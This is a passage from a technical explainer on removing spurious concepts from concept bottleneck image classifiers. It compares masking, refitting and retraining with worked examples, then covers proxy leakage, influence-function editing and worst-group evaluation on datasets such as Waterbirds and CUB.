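| Refitting | All the weights of f | g and the other concept scores | How well can the remaining scores predict the answer? |
| Retraining | g and f | The images, the task labels and the other concept labels | What model would training have produced without this concept? |

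Papers name these operations inconsistently, so a name may not show which one was performed. Enouen and Galhotra compare "Remove", which is masking, with "Retrain" on two models. For Post-hoc CBM, which scores written concepts with CLIP, "Retrain" means training only the final linear layer again, which is refitting. For PIP-Net, whose concepts are recurring image patches, it means fine-tuning the whole network. Hu and colleagues use "retrain" for training both parts from scratch.

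Hu and colleagues prove that when f is linear, dropping a concept from the list gives exactly the same totals as keeping it with a score of zero, so looking for a zero in the code doesn't settle the matter either. The important difference is whether anyone retrained the other weights afterwards.

### A bird on a beach and a bird in a field

Suppose a model scores how likely a bird is to be a seabird, using a sound concept t, "webbed feet", and a spurious concept s, "beach". Each concept equals 1 when present and −1 when absent, and each is present in half of the training photographs, so both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.8, which here means they match in 90% of the photographs. A least-squares fit gives each a weight of 0.5, making the score 0.5t + 0.5s.

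| Bird | Before deletion | After masking | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet, on a beach (t = 1, s = 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Webbed feet, in a field (t = 1, s = −1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Masking and refitting both make the background irrelevant, so the two birds now get the same score. But masking leaves "webbed feet" with the weight of 0.5 that it had when the model relied equally on "beach", while refitting raises this weight to 0.9.

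The difference doesn't matter here if the model classifies only by whether the score is above zero, but it does if, for example, a program accepts scores above 0.7 and sends the rest to a person. Before deletion, the program accepts the bird on the beach and refers the bird in the field. After masking it refers both, and after refitting it accepts both.

Most CBMs code concepts as 1 for present and 0 for absent, so masking "beach" also has the side effect of treating every photograph as if it showed no beach. If "beach" had a weight of 2 for seabirds and appeared in 60% of photographs, masking it would lower the average seabird total by 1.2 and shift predictions towards other birds. Adding a constant 1.2 to the seabird total corrects this shift. Refitting f makes this adjustment automatically if f has a constant term.

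### Where the deleted weight goes

The new weight of 0.9 follows from a short calculation. Write the original fit as

y = a·t + b·s + e,

where a and b are the weights and e is the error that remains, which least squares makes uncorrelated with both concepts. Now predict the deleted concept from the kept one:

s = d·t + r.

Here d is the slope, and r is the part of s that t can't predict, so r is uncorrelated with t. Substituting this for s gives

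y = (a + d·b)·t + (b·r + e).

Nothing in the last bracket is correlated with t, so a + d·b must be the least-squares weight for t on its own. In words:

**new weight = old weight + (slope of the deleted concept on the kept one) × (deleted weight).**

For standardised concepts, the slope equals the correlation, so the new weight is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. With several kept concepts, the slopes come from regressing the deleted concept on all of them together. The rule is an approximation for most classifiers because they minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error.

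By the same algebra, refitting changes a score by −b·r, where b is the deleted weight and r is the part of the deleted concept that the kept one couldn't predict. For the bird on the beach, r is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the score falls by 0.1. For the bird in the field, r is −1 − 0.8 = −1.8, and the score rises by 0.9. In these data, nine photographs in ten follow the usual pattern, and refitting changes their scores by only 0.1. It changes the scores of the rest by 0.9, while masking changes every score by 0.5.

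### The signal survives under another name

In that example, all the transferred weight went to a sound concept. But the formula moves weight to whatever concepts are correlated with the deleted one, whether or not they are sound, and the concept most correlated with a spurious one is often spurious too.

Suppose the list also contains "water", which is uncorrelated with the sound concepts but has a correlation of 0.9 with "beach". Before deletion, "beach" has a weight of 0.6 and "water" only 0.1. After someone deletes "beach" and refits f, the weight of "water" is

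0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64.

For a bird on a beach with water in view, the background adds 0.64 to the score after refitting, down from 0.7. "Beach" no longer appears in the explanation, but the model relies on the background almost as much as before. Masking would have cut the background's contribution to 0.1. Refitting restores useful weight to the sound concepts but also spurious weight to the proxies, in proportions that depend on the correlations, so it isn't always better than masking.

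Enouen and Galhotra found that proxies replaced deleted concepts on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In the original Post-hoc CBM, the five most important concepts for landbirds included "forest" and "tree". After deletion and refitting, "bamboo" was in the top five instead. For waterbirds, "water" was among the top concepts after "beach" and "sea" were deleted. Accuracy in the hardest groups (covered in a later section) also showed that the model still depended on backgrounds.

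It therefore makes sense to delete related concepts as a group, because testing them one at a time can be misleading. *ReCAP* (2026), which concerns models that query concepts one by one, points out that if two concepts are duplicates, removing either can leave the prediction unchanged, although removing both changes it. In the linear example, this happens with two identical concepts that each have a weight of 0.5. Deleting one and refitting gives the other a weight of 1.0 and leaves every prediction the same. Someone who tested each concept this way might conclude that the model used neither. *ReCAP* avoids the problem by removing one concept at a time and checking again before removing the next.

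Some newer models reconstruct missing concepts deliberately. *ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a CBM that learns how strongly concepts tend to occur together, imply one another or exclude one another, then uses the reliable scores to correct the doubtful ones. To estimate a missing concept, it adds up the evidence for and against the concept's presence and takes the share in favour. Suppose "beach" is missing, "sand" has a score of 0.9 and a co-occurrence strength of 0.8 with "beach", and "waves" has a score of 0.7 and a strength of 0.6. If both sources count as fully reliable, the evidence for "beach" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 1.14 and the evidence against it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.26. The estimate is 1.14 / 1.40 = 0.81.

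This recovery is useful when a score is missing by accident, and Sui and colleagues found that it improved both concept and task predictions. But it would undo a deliberate deletion. If someone only marks "beach" as unavailable, such a model will fill it in again from "sand" and "waves". The deletion also has to remove the concept's relations to the others, and even then f can still use "sand" and "waves".

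### What retraining adds

Refitting can only reweight the scores that g already produces. Retraining can change the scores themselves, but under sequential training it does so only through a limited mechanism.

The concept loss has one term per concept, so deleting "beach" drops one term and leaves the others unchanged. If each concept had its own network, training would find the same solution for "webbed feet" with or without the "beach" term, apart from random variation between runs. The remaining scores would stay the same, so retraining would give the same result as refitting.

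In practice the concepts share every layer of the network except the last, which has separate weights for each concept. The "beach" labels had trained the shared layers to detect sand and surf. Without those labels, the layers can learn somewhat different features, which changes the other concepts' scores. The size of the change depends on the network and the data, and the scores may not improve. The photographs still contain sand, so if most training photographs of webbed feet show a beach, g can still learn to score "webbed feet" partly from sand, and nothing in the retraining discourages this.

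Joint training gives the deleted information another way to affect predictions, because the task loss also trains g. If "beach" helped predict the training labels, deleting it raises the task loss, and retraining can lower that loss by making g encode information about the beach in the remaining concept scores, even though their names don't mention it.

### Leakage through the decimals

Most CBMs pass soft scores such as 0.75 to f instead of a yes or no, and these scores can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose g scores "webbed feet" at 0.95 for a webbed-footed bird on a beach and at 0.75 for one in a field. Both scores correctly count as "present", so concept accuracy is perfect. But if f gives the concept a weight of 3, the beach adds 0.6 to the seabird total, even though the list has no "beach" concept.

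Mahinpei and colleagues drew attention to this kind of leakage in 2021, and Havasi and colleagues proposed ways to address it in 2022. The early work also found that sequentially trained models leak about as much as jointly trained ones. This can happen even though the task loss never reaches g in sequential training. If the training data contains more webbed feet on sand, g can be more confident about them there, and f can learn to use that difference. Refitting f on soft scores gives it another chance to do so.

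More recent work has measured what happens to leakage when concepts are missing. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare how much a concept's score reveals about the task label with how much its true value reveals:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the task label y. I(c, y) is how much knowing the true concept c reduces that uncertainty, and I(ĉ, y) is how much knowing the predicted score ĉ reduces it. If the true value of "webbed feet" removes 10% of the uncertainty and its predicted score removes 25%, CTL is 0.15. A companion measure captures how much more information the scores contain about one another than the true concepts do. Across eight versions of the datasets, models with a higher CTL tended to lose more accuracy when given true concept values, with correlations between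 0.49 and 0.84.

They then trained jointly on shortened concept lists, which amounts to retraining after a large deletion. By their criterion, leakage was higher with the shortened list in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and concept-loss weight. On CUB they kept 22 of the 112 concepts. A classifier given the true values of all 112 identified every species correctly, but with only the 22 it reached 83.6%, so the deleted concepts contained information that the remaining ones lacked. Yet CBMs trained with a small weight on the concept loss were about as accurate with the short list as with the full one. Accuracy fell only when that weight was large. With the small weight, the scores of the remaining concepts also contained the missing information.

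Concept embedding models, which give f a list of numbers for each concept, have even more room to do this. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier results in which such models kept essentially the same accuracy on CUB with up to 90% of the concepts deleted. These experiments deleted useful concepts, not spurious ones, but joint training rewards the model for keeping any information that lowers the task loss on the training data, and a spurious concept supplies such information by definition.

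Rounding the scores is a simple test for this kind of leakage. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of two types of robot, whose true concepts they knew, along with the rule linking those concepts to the type. They replaced each model's scores with its own yes-or-no answers, so a score of 0.75 became 1. Rounding changes no answer and should do little harm to a model that uses only the concepts. However, models whose concepts came from automated pipelines had relied on the decimals, and rounding lowered their accuracy about as much as supplying the true concept values did. For an ordinary CBM with labels from CLIP, supplying the true values of every concept cut accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, not far above chance for two types.

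Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, offer another information-based measure of leakage. The measure tracked leakage well in synthetic data, where they could control the true amount, but its stability depended on the type of classifier used to estimate it.

Rounding can also be a permanent part of the model. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes hard CBMs, which round every score before passing it to f. When a deletion removes information, a hard model's accuracy is more likely to fall, whereas a soft model's accuracy may hide the loss. Rounding doesn't stop proxies, though, because a "water" concept still works as a yes or no, and so does a "webbed feet" score that g has based on the sand.

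### How accuracy depends on what remains

Hu and colleagues tested on CUB whether it matters which concepts are deleted. They ranked the concepts by an influence function, a formula the next section explains, then deleted between one and ten concepts from either end of the ranking and retrained the model. Deleting the ten most influential concepts lowered the F1 score by more than 0.025, while deleting the ten least influential changed it by less than 0.005. Lin and colleagues report the same pattern in their extended version, where deleting the ten most influential concepts lowered F1 from about 0.780 to below 0.755.

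The ranking clearly separates concepts whose deletion changes the average from those whose deletion doesn't. A spurious concept that the model relies on, such as "beach", would rank among the most influential, though Lin and colleagues suggest that finding the least influential concepts also helps keep a model from relying too much on spurious features.

Even deleting the model's ten most influential concepts, about a tenth of the list, lowered F1 by only a few hundredths. The remaining 102 concepts could largely replace them, which makes sense because each species has the same concept labels in every photograph and many different subsets of those labels are enough to recognise it.

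When a model has a short list of concepts, fewer of them can substitute for a deleted one. The main results of Hu and colleagues allow a rough comparison between a short list and a long one, if models retrained after a change to one concept label in 3% of the examples stand in for the undamaged model. Deleting one of the ten concepts for the OAI knee x-rays at random lowered F1 from 0.883 to 0.845. Deleting ten of CUB's 112 lowered it from 0.797 to 0.781. The OAI result also varied much more between repetitions, presumably because it mattered which sign of arthritis the model lost. The actual CUB loss may be smaller, since the ranking test started from an F1 of about 0.780.

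*Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a fuller picture of how accuracy depends on the length of the list, with ordinary CBMs of different sizes as a baseline:

| Number of concepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 512 | 92.6% |
| 256 | 92.3% |
| 128 | 91.3% |
| 64 | 89.8% |
| 32 | 84.0% |
| 16 | 72.0% |
| 8 | 63.5% |

Cutting the number of concepts from 512 to 128 lowers accuracy by 1.4 points, while cutting it from 32 to 8 lowers accuracy by more than 20. Choosing the concepts carefully changes how many can be deleted before accuracy starts to collapse. *ANYBOTTLE*, the method that keeps only the concepts a task needs, reached 90% of its full accuracy with 27 concepts or fewer on three image datasets, and 98% with a few more.

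These results suggest that deleting a few concepts from a model with hundreds will rarely reduce average accuracy much, because the remaining concepts carry much of the same information. The model can also use those concepts as proxies for the deleted ones, so unchanged average accuracy is weak evidence that it has stopped using the deleted information.

Deleting a concept can raise accuracy when its labels are bad enough. Lin and colleagues flipped labels in a tenth of CUB's concepts and trained a model. When they deleted the corrupted concepts and retrained it, performance recovered.

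### What an unchanged average can hide

The change in average accuracy after a deletion reflects only the difbetween the number of predictions the deletion corrects and the number it breaks. CUB has 5,794 test photographs. If deleting a concept makes 420 wrong predictions right and 400 right predictions wrong, the net gain is 20 photographs, or about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. But 820 predictions, 14% of the total, have changed, plus any that switched from one wrong species to another. Similarly, a change in F1 of less than 0.005 can come from very few changed predictions or from hundreds.

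Sometimes the repair is meant to change predictions in this way. In the earlier collection of seabirds and warblers, a model that relies only on the beach gets 190 of the 200 birds right. Suppose that after the deletion of "beach" the model relies only on beaks, and gets ten other birds wrong because their beaks are hidden. It still gets 190 right, but 20 predictions have changed. At the coastal reserve, where half of each group is on the beach, the old model would be right half of the time, while the new one would still be right about 95% of the time if beaks were hidden no more often there.

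The harm can also be concentrated in one group. In one experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the concept for whether a robot's feet were pointy or flat with six specific foot shapes that appeared in the training pictures. In the test, 40% of the robots had other foot shapes, so all six concepts were "absent" and the model had no information about their feet. With every concept corrected, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, against 91% for a model that had the original concept. On the other robots, the two models scored 92% and 93%. The average loss across all robots was about six points, much smaller than the 14-point loss for robots with new foot shapes.

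In another of their experiments, deleting a concept did harm that appeared only when people corrected the model. Whether a robot has knees helps to determine its type, but in these pictures the concept predictor could only guess. The researchers imposed a rule that knees must not count against one of the types, which forced the concept's weight to zero. A practitioner might well choose this rule, since robots of both types have knees. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and before any corrections the model with the zero weight was more accurate on test pictures than the original, because it no longer used the guesses. But when someone supplied the true value of every concept, the original gained about 8 points and the other model only 1 or 2, which left the original ahead. Someone who checked only the accuracy before corrections would have approved the deletion, even though it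 removed a sound concept that a person could detect.

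## Estimating the effect of deletion without retraining

Retraining shows what the model would have been without a concept, but it is slow. Hu and colleagues took about an hour and a half on one graphics card to retrain a CUB model after a deletion, and more than four hours for the OAI knee x-rays. That is manageable for one deletion, but testing the deletion of each of CUB's 112 concepts in turn would take nearly a week.

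Their method, Editable CBM, approximates the retrained model from the existing one in about 35 seconds on CUB. Lin and colleagues use the same calculation for concepts in Controllable CBM and add a way to include new training examples. Both methods use influence functions, an old statistical tool.

### One step towards the new minimum

Training searches for the parameters with the lowest loss, and at the lowest point the slope of the loss is zero. Deleting part of the training data changes the loss, so the old parameters are no longer at the bottom and the slope there is no longer zero. A Newton step uses this slope, together with the curvature (how quickly the slope changes), to jump to where the new bottom should be:

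new parameters = old parameters − slope / curvature.

A network has many parameters, so the slope is a list of numbers, the gradient ∇L, and the curvature is a square table, the Hessian H. Dividing then means multiplying by the inverse of the table:

θ_new = θ − H⁻¹ ∇L(θ).

For example, a model might have a single parameter θ, which it predicts for every input, and a loss of ½(θ − z)² for each training number z. If the training numbers are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, the best θ is their mean, 10. After the 30 is deleted, the total loss over the remaining numbers has a slope of 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 20 at θ = 10 and a curvature of 4, one for each number. A Newton step from there gives 10 − 20/4 = 5, exactly the mean of the four remaining numbers.

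An influence function instead gives the examples to be deleted an adjustable weight. In the version set out in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), an adjustment of 0 leaves a group of examples as it was and −1 removes it. The influence function measures how fast the parameters begin to change as the adjustment moves away from 0, and assumes that rate stays constant down to −1. In its classical form, which leaves the weights of the other examples alone, it uses the curvature from before the deletion. That curvature was 5, so the estimate is 10 − 20/5 = 6, which captures only four-fifths of the actual change. In this example the shortfall equals the share of the data deleted, so it is negligible for one photograph in 6,000 but large for a third of the collection.

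Papers use "influence function" for both calculations. Hu and colleagues' main theorems for concepts use the curvature after the deletion, so the estimates they give are Newton steps.

### Keeping an empty row

Deleting a concept, unlike deleting a photograph, makes the network smaller. The last layer of the concept predictor g has one row of weights per concept, and the task predictor f has one weight per concept for each species. Hu and colleagues use a ResNet-18 for g, whose last layer has 512 inputs. Deleting ten concepts from CUB, which has 200 species, therefore removes 5,120 weights from g and 2,000 from f. A Newton step changes the values of the weights but not how many there are, so it can't produce the smaller model.

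Their solution is to aim for a model of the old size that behaves like the smaller one:

1. Keep the deleted concept's row in g, but hold it at zero so that the concept always scores 0.
2. Move the rest of g one Newton step towards the minimum of the loss on the remaining concepts: g_new = g − H_g⁻¹ · Σ ∇L_C^j(g), summed over the training images and every concept j that stays.
3. Compute the new concept scores for all the training images, and move f one step towards the minimum of the task loss on those scores: f_new = f − H_f⁻¹ · Σ ∇L_Y(f(g_new(x)), y), summed over the images.
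4. Remove the empty rows from both parts.

The last two steps depend on a lemma from the previous section that, with a linear f, setting a concept's score to 0 gives the same totals as dropping the concept. So a model with the zeros and a model without them have the same loss on every training example. Finding the best f is therefore the same problem for both, and removing the empty rows at the end changes nothing.

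Many CBMs pass the raw outputs of g through a function that maps them to scores between 0 and 1, so a raw output of 0 becomes a score of 0.5. The code therefore has to set the deleted concept's score to 0 after applying this function. If it sets the raw output to 0 instead, every total still includes half the concept's weight, and dropping the row shifts the predictions.

The step for g undoes the effect of the deleted labels. Suppose g has one parameter v that all its concepts share, with a loss of (v − 1)² for "webbed feet" and (v − 3)² for "beach". Training on both sets v to 2, where the two slopes are 2 and −2 and cancel. Without the beach term, the slope is 2 and the curvature is 2, so the step moves v to 1, the best value for webbed feet alone. If each concept had its own parameters, each slope would already be zero and the step would leave g unchanged, consistent with the earlier conclusion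 that retraining adds nothing to refitting when concepts share no layers.

The derivation assumes sequential training. Step 2 leaves out the task loss, so the method can't predict how joint retraining would push information about the beach into the scores of other concepts.

### The step on two concepts

In the previous section's two-concept model, "webbed feet" (t) and "beach" (s) each had a weight of 0.5, and refitting raised the weight of webbed feet to 0.9. The concept values are given in that model, so only f has to change.

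With the beach score set to zero, the model predicts 0.5t. For a loss of half the squared error, the slope is the average of (0.5t − y) · t. The average of t² is 1 and the average of y · t is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, which makes the slope 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. The curvature is the average of t², which is 1. The step gives

0.5 − (−0.4) / 1 = 0.9,

exactly the refitted weight. It is exact because squared error has the same curvature everywhere, so one step reaches the bottom from any distance.

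The result depends on using the curvature after the deletion. The theorem in Hu and colleagues uses this curvature, but the step-by-step algorithm in their appendix computes f's curvature from the old scores, in which "beach" still varies. In this example, that multiplies the step by 1 / (1 − 0.8²), or 2.8, and the weight lands at 1.61, further from 0.9 than the 0.5 that plain masking would have left. The weight overshoots because the step also lowers the weight of "beach" to −0.39 to compensate, and the algorithm then discards that weight.

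The simplest way to avoid the problem is to retrain f instead of approximating it. Hu and colleagues remark that a single linear layer takes so little compute to train that refitting f directly is "more practical and accurate" than the approximation.

Even with the right curvature, a Newton step is no longer exact for cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers use, because the curvature of that loss changes with the weights. Suppose the probability that a bird is a seabird is σ(t + s), where σ is the same squeezing function as before, so the original weights are 1 and 1. Refitting on webbed feet alone gives a weight of 1.68. One Newton step from 1 reaches 1.57 and a second reaches 1.67, but taking a few more would amount to refitting.

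An accurate estimate of retraining also has the faults of retraining. In the earlier example, a Newton step would give the proxy "water" a weight of 0.64, the same as refitting did.

### Curvature for millions of weights

ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has more than 100 trillion entries, too many to store. Inverting it would be unreliable even if it could be stored. A deep network's loss is almost flat in many directions, and dividing by a curvature close to zero gives an enormous step. In other directions the loss curves downwards, and there a Newton step moves towards a maximum instead of a minimum.

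Hu and colleagues deal with the second problem by replacing the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which they build from products of the slopes for individual training examples. Its curvature is never negative. They handle the flat directions with damping, which adds a small number δ to the curvature in every direction. If the slope is 0.01 and the curvature is 0.0001, damping with δ = 0.01 reduces the step from 100 to about 1.

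Damping also handles the empty row, where slope and curvature are both zero. The program computes 0/δ instead of 0/0, so the row doesn't change. However, damping makes every other step too short. In the two-concept example, δ = 0.1 would leave the weight at 0.5 + 0.4/1.1 = 0.86.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the table small enough by ignoring interactions between layers and approximating each layer's curvature from two much smaller tables. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the loss responds to the layer's outputs. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its full curvature table would have about 69 billion entries, while the two small tables have about half a million in total. The eigenvalue correction then replaces the curvature values implied by the two tables with the average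 squared slope measured along their main directions.

For a network that fits its training labels almost perfectly, the slope is close to zero for every concept, including the deleted one, so a damped step predicts almost no change in g. Retraining from a new random start might still produce quite different scores, because the deleted labels affected training throughout, not just its end point.

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the edited g can be from the retrained one, provided the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), which a deep network's isn't. They describe the bound as growing linearly with the number of deleted concepts, though their formula also contains the square of that number. The bound is too loose to be much use, because their proof adds two terms that should partly cancel. The same assumptions give a tighter bound for the unedited g. The evidence for the method therefore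 has to come from experiments.

### How close it comes to retraining

In the main tests, Hu and colleagues randomly deleted one of the ten concepts in OAI, or ten of the 112 in CUB, and repeated this with five random seeds. They compared the edited model's F1 score with that of a model retrained from scratch. The figures for Derm7pt, the skin-lesion dataset, come from Lin and colleagues.

| Dataset | F1, retrained | F1, edited with EK-FAC | F1, edited without EK-FAC | Minutes, retrained | Minutes, edited with EK-FAC |
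|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAI | 0.8448 | 0.8403 | 0.8214 | 258.84 | 2.36 |
| CUB | 0.7811 | 0.7787 | 0.7579 | 87.21 | 0.59 |
| CelebA | 0.3776 | 0.3761 | 0.3609 | 355.85 | 2.48 |
| Derm7pt | 0.7697 | 0.7609 | 0.7421 | 36.11 | 0.30 |

Models edited with EK-FAC score close to retrained ones. By the rough comparison in the previous section, deletion lowered F1 by about 0.038 on OAI and 0.016 on CUB. The EK-FAC version's F1 differs from the retrained model's by 0.0045 on OAI and 0.0024 on CUB, or about an eighth and a seventh of those effects. Without EK-FAC, the difference on CUB is 0.023, larger than the effect of deletion itself. Hu and colleagues suspect that inverting the plain Hessian was imprecise and unstable, so the improvement may come as much from damping as from EK-FAC.

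The CelebA results add little, because the retrained score varied by 0.035 between runs, more than any of the differences in the CelebA row. The largest gap for the EK-FAC version is on Derm7pt, which has only 1,011 images. On the other three datasets, Lin and colleagues report the same retraining results as Hu and colleagues to the fourth decimal place, so Lin and colleagues' paper adds a dataset but doesn't independently repeat the earlier comparison.

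The reported speed-ups are inconsistent. According to the table, editing is between 110 and 150 times as fast as retraining and takes less than 1% of the time. But in the text, Hu and colleagues describe the saving as "approximately 22-30% of the computational time required for retraining", and later call the method "more than three times faster". The conference version of their paper does not explain the difference. Lin and colleagues give a speed-up of over 100 times in one paragraph and more than three times in another, where they discuss larger edits. None of the smaller figures matches the measured times.

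### What these tests leave open

Random deletion tests whether editing agrees with retraining, but it can't show whether either is a good idea. The deleted concepts were mostly sound, and removing them generally made the models worse, so an editing method could score perfectly on this test by reproducing that decline exactly.

Models with equal average scores can also differ in many individual predictions, as the previous section showed. A better test would measure how often the edited and retrained models predict the same species, and compare that with the rate for two retrained models that differ only in random seed. If the two rates were about equal, editing would be a good substitute for retraining for individual birds as well as on average.

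The table also lacks two simple baselines, masking the concepts, which takes no training, and refitting f on the existing scores, which takes little. Either might come as close to the retrained F1 as the method does, especially on CUB, where the remaining concepts can largely replace the deleted ones. Without those rows, readers can't tell how much the step for g, the hard part of the method, contributes.

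Hu and colleagues deleted CUB concepts one at a time, retrained after each deletion, and ranked the concepts by how much performance fell. They then made a second ranking using edits instead of retraining. Nine concepts were in the top ten of both rankings. The method is probably best used for screening, since 112 edits take a little over an hour. Someone could rank every concept this way, pick a few candidates for deletion, and retrain only for those.

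The papers also describe an edit for single wrong labels, which an earlier section recommended correcting before updating the model. For each affected concept, the edit subtracts the slope with the old label from the slope with the corrected one. It then moves g by minus H⁻¹ times the sum of these differences and updates f. The edited CUB model scored 0.7963 and the retrained one 0.7971. However, the test changed one label in each of 3% of the images, about 180 of the roughly 670,000 concept labels in CUB's training set, so an unedited model might well have scored the same.

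Hu and colleagues tested whether deleting photographs removed their information from the model. They used a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an image was in its training set. Before the edit, the average attack score was 0.0635 for 200 training photographs and 0.0495 for 200 photographs the model had never seen. Editing out the 200 training photographs lowered their average score to 0.0521, closing about four-fifths of the gap. Hu and colleagues report no such test for deleted concepts, whose information may remain in the other concepts' scores.

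### Corrupting concepts and deleting them again

The experiment by Hu and colleagues mentioned earlier comes closer to an actual repair. They flipped labels in a tenth of CUB's concepts, then deleted those concepts to compare editing the model with retraining it. Both improved the model, and the edited version did nearly as well as the retrained one.

Lin and colleagues report the same experiment in more detail, along with parallel tests in which they corrupted species labels or scattered concept labels. With a tenth of the species labels corrupted, accuracy was about 0.773, and editing those photographs out raised it to about 0.796. They conclude that editing keeps "over 99% of the recovery gain" from retraining, but their figures don't establish this. For a gain of 0.023, the accuracies after editing and retraining would have to differ by less than about 0.0002, and the reported differences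 are "less than 0.003" for scattered concept labels and below 0.002 for species labels in a related test.

That related test removed the corruption in ten rounds. Each round deleted 1% of the concepts, or about one concept, and edited the model left by the previous round. Approximation errors did not accumulate, even though no round started from a properly trained model. Performance rose from round to round, as it did with retraining.

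At the concept level, though, the edited model stayed below the retrained one by a constant amount through all ten rounds. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of removing concepts. The formula may explain why the gap didn't grow. Step 2 uses the whole slope of the remaining concepts' loss at the current parameters, so if one round leaves g slightly off, the next round's slope includes that error and the step partly corrects it. Damping and the simplified curvature are plausible reasons the gap never closed, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

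So repeated editing seems safe for a while, though it causes a small lasting loss. Occasional retraining could recover it.

The experiment is an easy case in two respects. The researchers knew which concepts they had corrupted, and they used flips, which add noise without tying the concept to anything else in the picture. Deleting "beach" is harder because the model can shift its weight to "sand" and "water". Neither paper tests deleting a concept that is correctly labelled but spurious, though both give spurious concepts as a reason for the method.

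### Larger deletions

Deleting a concept is a large change by the standards of influence functions. Dropping one of OAI's ten concepts removes a tenth of the terms in the concept loss, and dropping 20 of CUB's removes 18%. When Hu and colleagues deleted between 2 and 20 concepts from CUB, the edited model's F1 score was usually about 0.0025 below the retrained model's, with exceptions at the concept level. Lin and colleagues describe a slight divergence as the number of deleted concepts rises.

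Research on deleting training examples gives some idea of how accurate such estimates are likely to be. In 2019 Koh, Ang, Teo and Liang estimated the effect of deleting large groups of examples, mostly in simple linear classifiers, and compared the estimates with the results of retraining. The estimates ranked the groups well but often got the size of the effect badly wrong. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) traces the error to two approximations. One treats the parameters as moving in a straight line as the whole group is deleted, and the other treats the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test image, as a linear function of the parameters.

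In logistic regression, the second approximation seems to add little error. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) removed sets of examples, retrained to get the true effect, and compared several estimates with it. Recomputing the quantity from the estimated parameters gave nearly the same answer as the straight-line version, as the 2019 study also found. The error therefore more likely comes from the parameter estimate, which is a reason to use the curvature after deletion.

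In 2021 Basu, Pope and Feizi tested influence functions on deep networks and found the estimates fragile. *IMU* (2025) reports that in their study the estimates' accuracy depended on the network's depth, width and regularisation, among other things, and that the estimates often failed to predict the effects of retraining. Hu and colleagues cite the study only as an example of applying influence functions to image classification. *IMU* adds that later work has defended using them in deep networks. Its own method avoids the problem by applying influence functions only to the final classifier.

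This suggests that, in CBMs, influence functions are most reliable for f, which is linear and has a convex loss. But f can be refit so quickly that nobody needs an estimate. Using them for g would save hours of retraining, but they are least reliable for models like g.

Some recent experiments delete about as much data as these. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) used influence functions to remove the effect of all the horse images from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equal classes. Results improved markedly when the calculation used more training images, so a poor estimate may just reflect too small a sample. But the test was whether the network stopped recognising horses and still recognised everything else, and a network could pass it without resembling a retrained one.

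*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) compares its estimates with the proximal Bregman response function, a reference solution that has to stay near the trained network, rather than with a network retrained from scratch. This target is easier to match and arguably fairer, since even two retrained networks can differ. But someone who wants to know what a retrained CBM would do needs a comparison with retraining.

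Both 2026 papers also warn about adding up single estimates. The standard influence of a group is the sum of its members' influences because the approximation is linear, but the true effect of removing the group may not be. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in the total. For concepts, the clearest example is the pair of duplicates from the previous section, whose separate estimates add up to zero even though deleting both may have a large effect.

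The formulas of Hu and colleagues can avoid this because they take a whole set of concepts and use the curvature that remains without them. Someone who suspects "beach", "sand" and "waves" should therefore delete all three in one edit instead of adding up the results of three separate edits.

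## Checking whether deletion made the model better

The influence-based edits in the previous section are designed to match a retrained model, but that model may still rely on backgrounds. To find out whether a deletion improved a model, researchers have to test the model on images where the spurious concept points to the wrong answer. In 2025 Enouen and Galhotra ran this test after deleting concepts that people had judged spurious. Masking made one of their two kinds of model much worse, and ordinary retraining helped only a little. Their method, CBDebug, usually helped more, though its results varied widely between runs.

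### Accuracy in the worst group

Most of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that combines birds cut out of CUB photographs with pictures of land or water. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups of training images:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that uses only the background gets 95% of these images right, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its lowest accuracy on any group, is zero.

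*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) defines the worst group by test accuracy, not by size, so an edit can change which group is worst. A deletion might raise accuracy on waterbirds on land but sharply lower it on waterbirds on water. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers that keep using visual cues after someone removes them, therefore also reports cue-aligned accuracy. This is the accuracy on images where the misleading cue agrees with the right answer, such as waterbirds on water, and it shows whether a correction damages predictions that were already right.

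### Six people and two kinds of model

Enouen and Galhotra chose two models that need no human concept labels. PIP-Net learns its own image patches, such as a clump of bamboo, and ended up with roughly 100 to 200 of them. Post-hoc CBM passes its CLIP scores to a sparse linear layer, which gives most concepts a weight of zero, so it used only about 10 to 30. Its concept list combined general words such as "beach" and "forest" with bird descriptions from CUB's attributes. Enouen and Galhotra added the bird descriptions because a model with only spurious concepts would have none left after the deletion.

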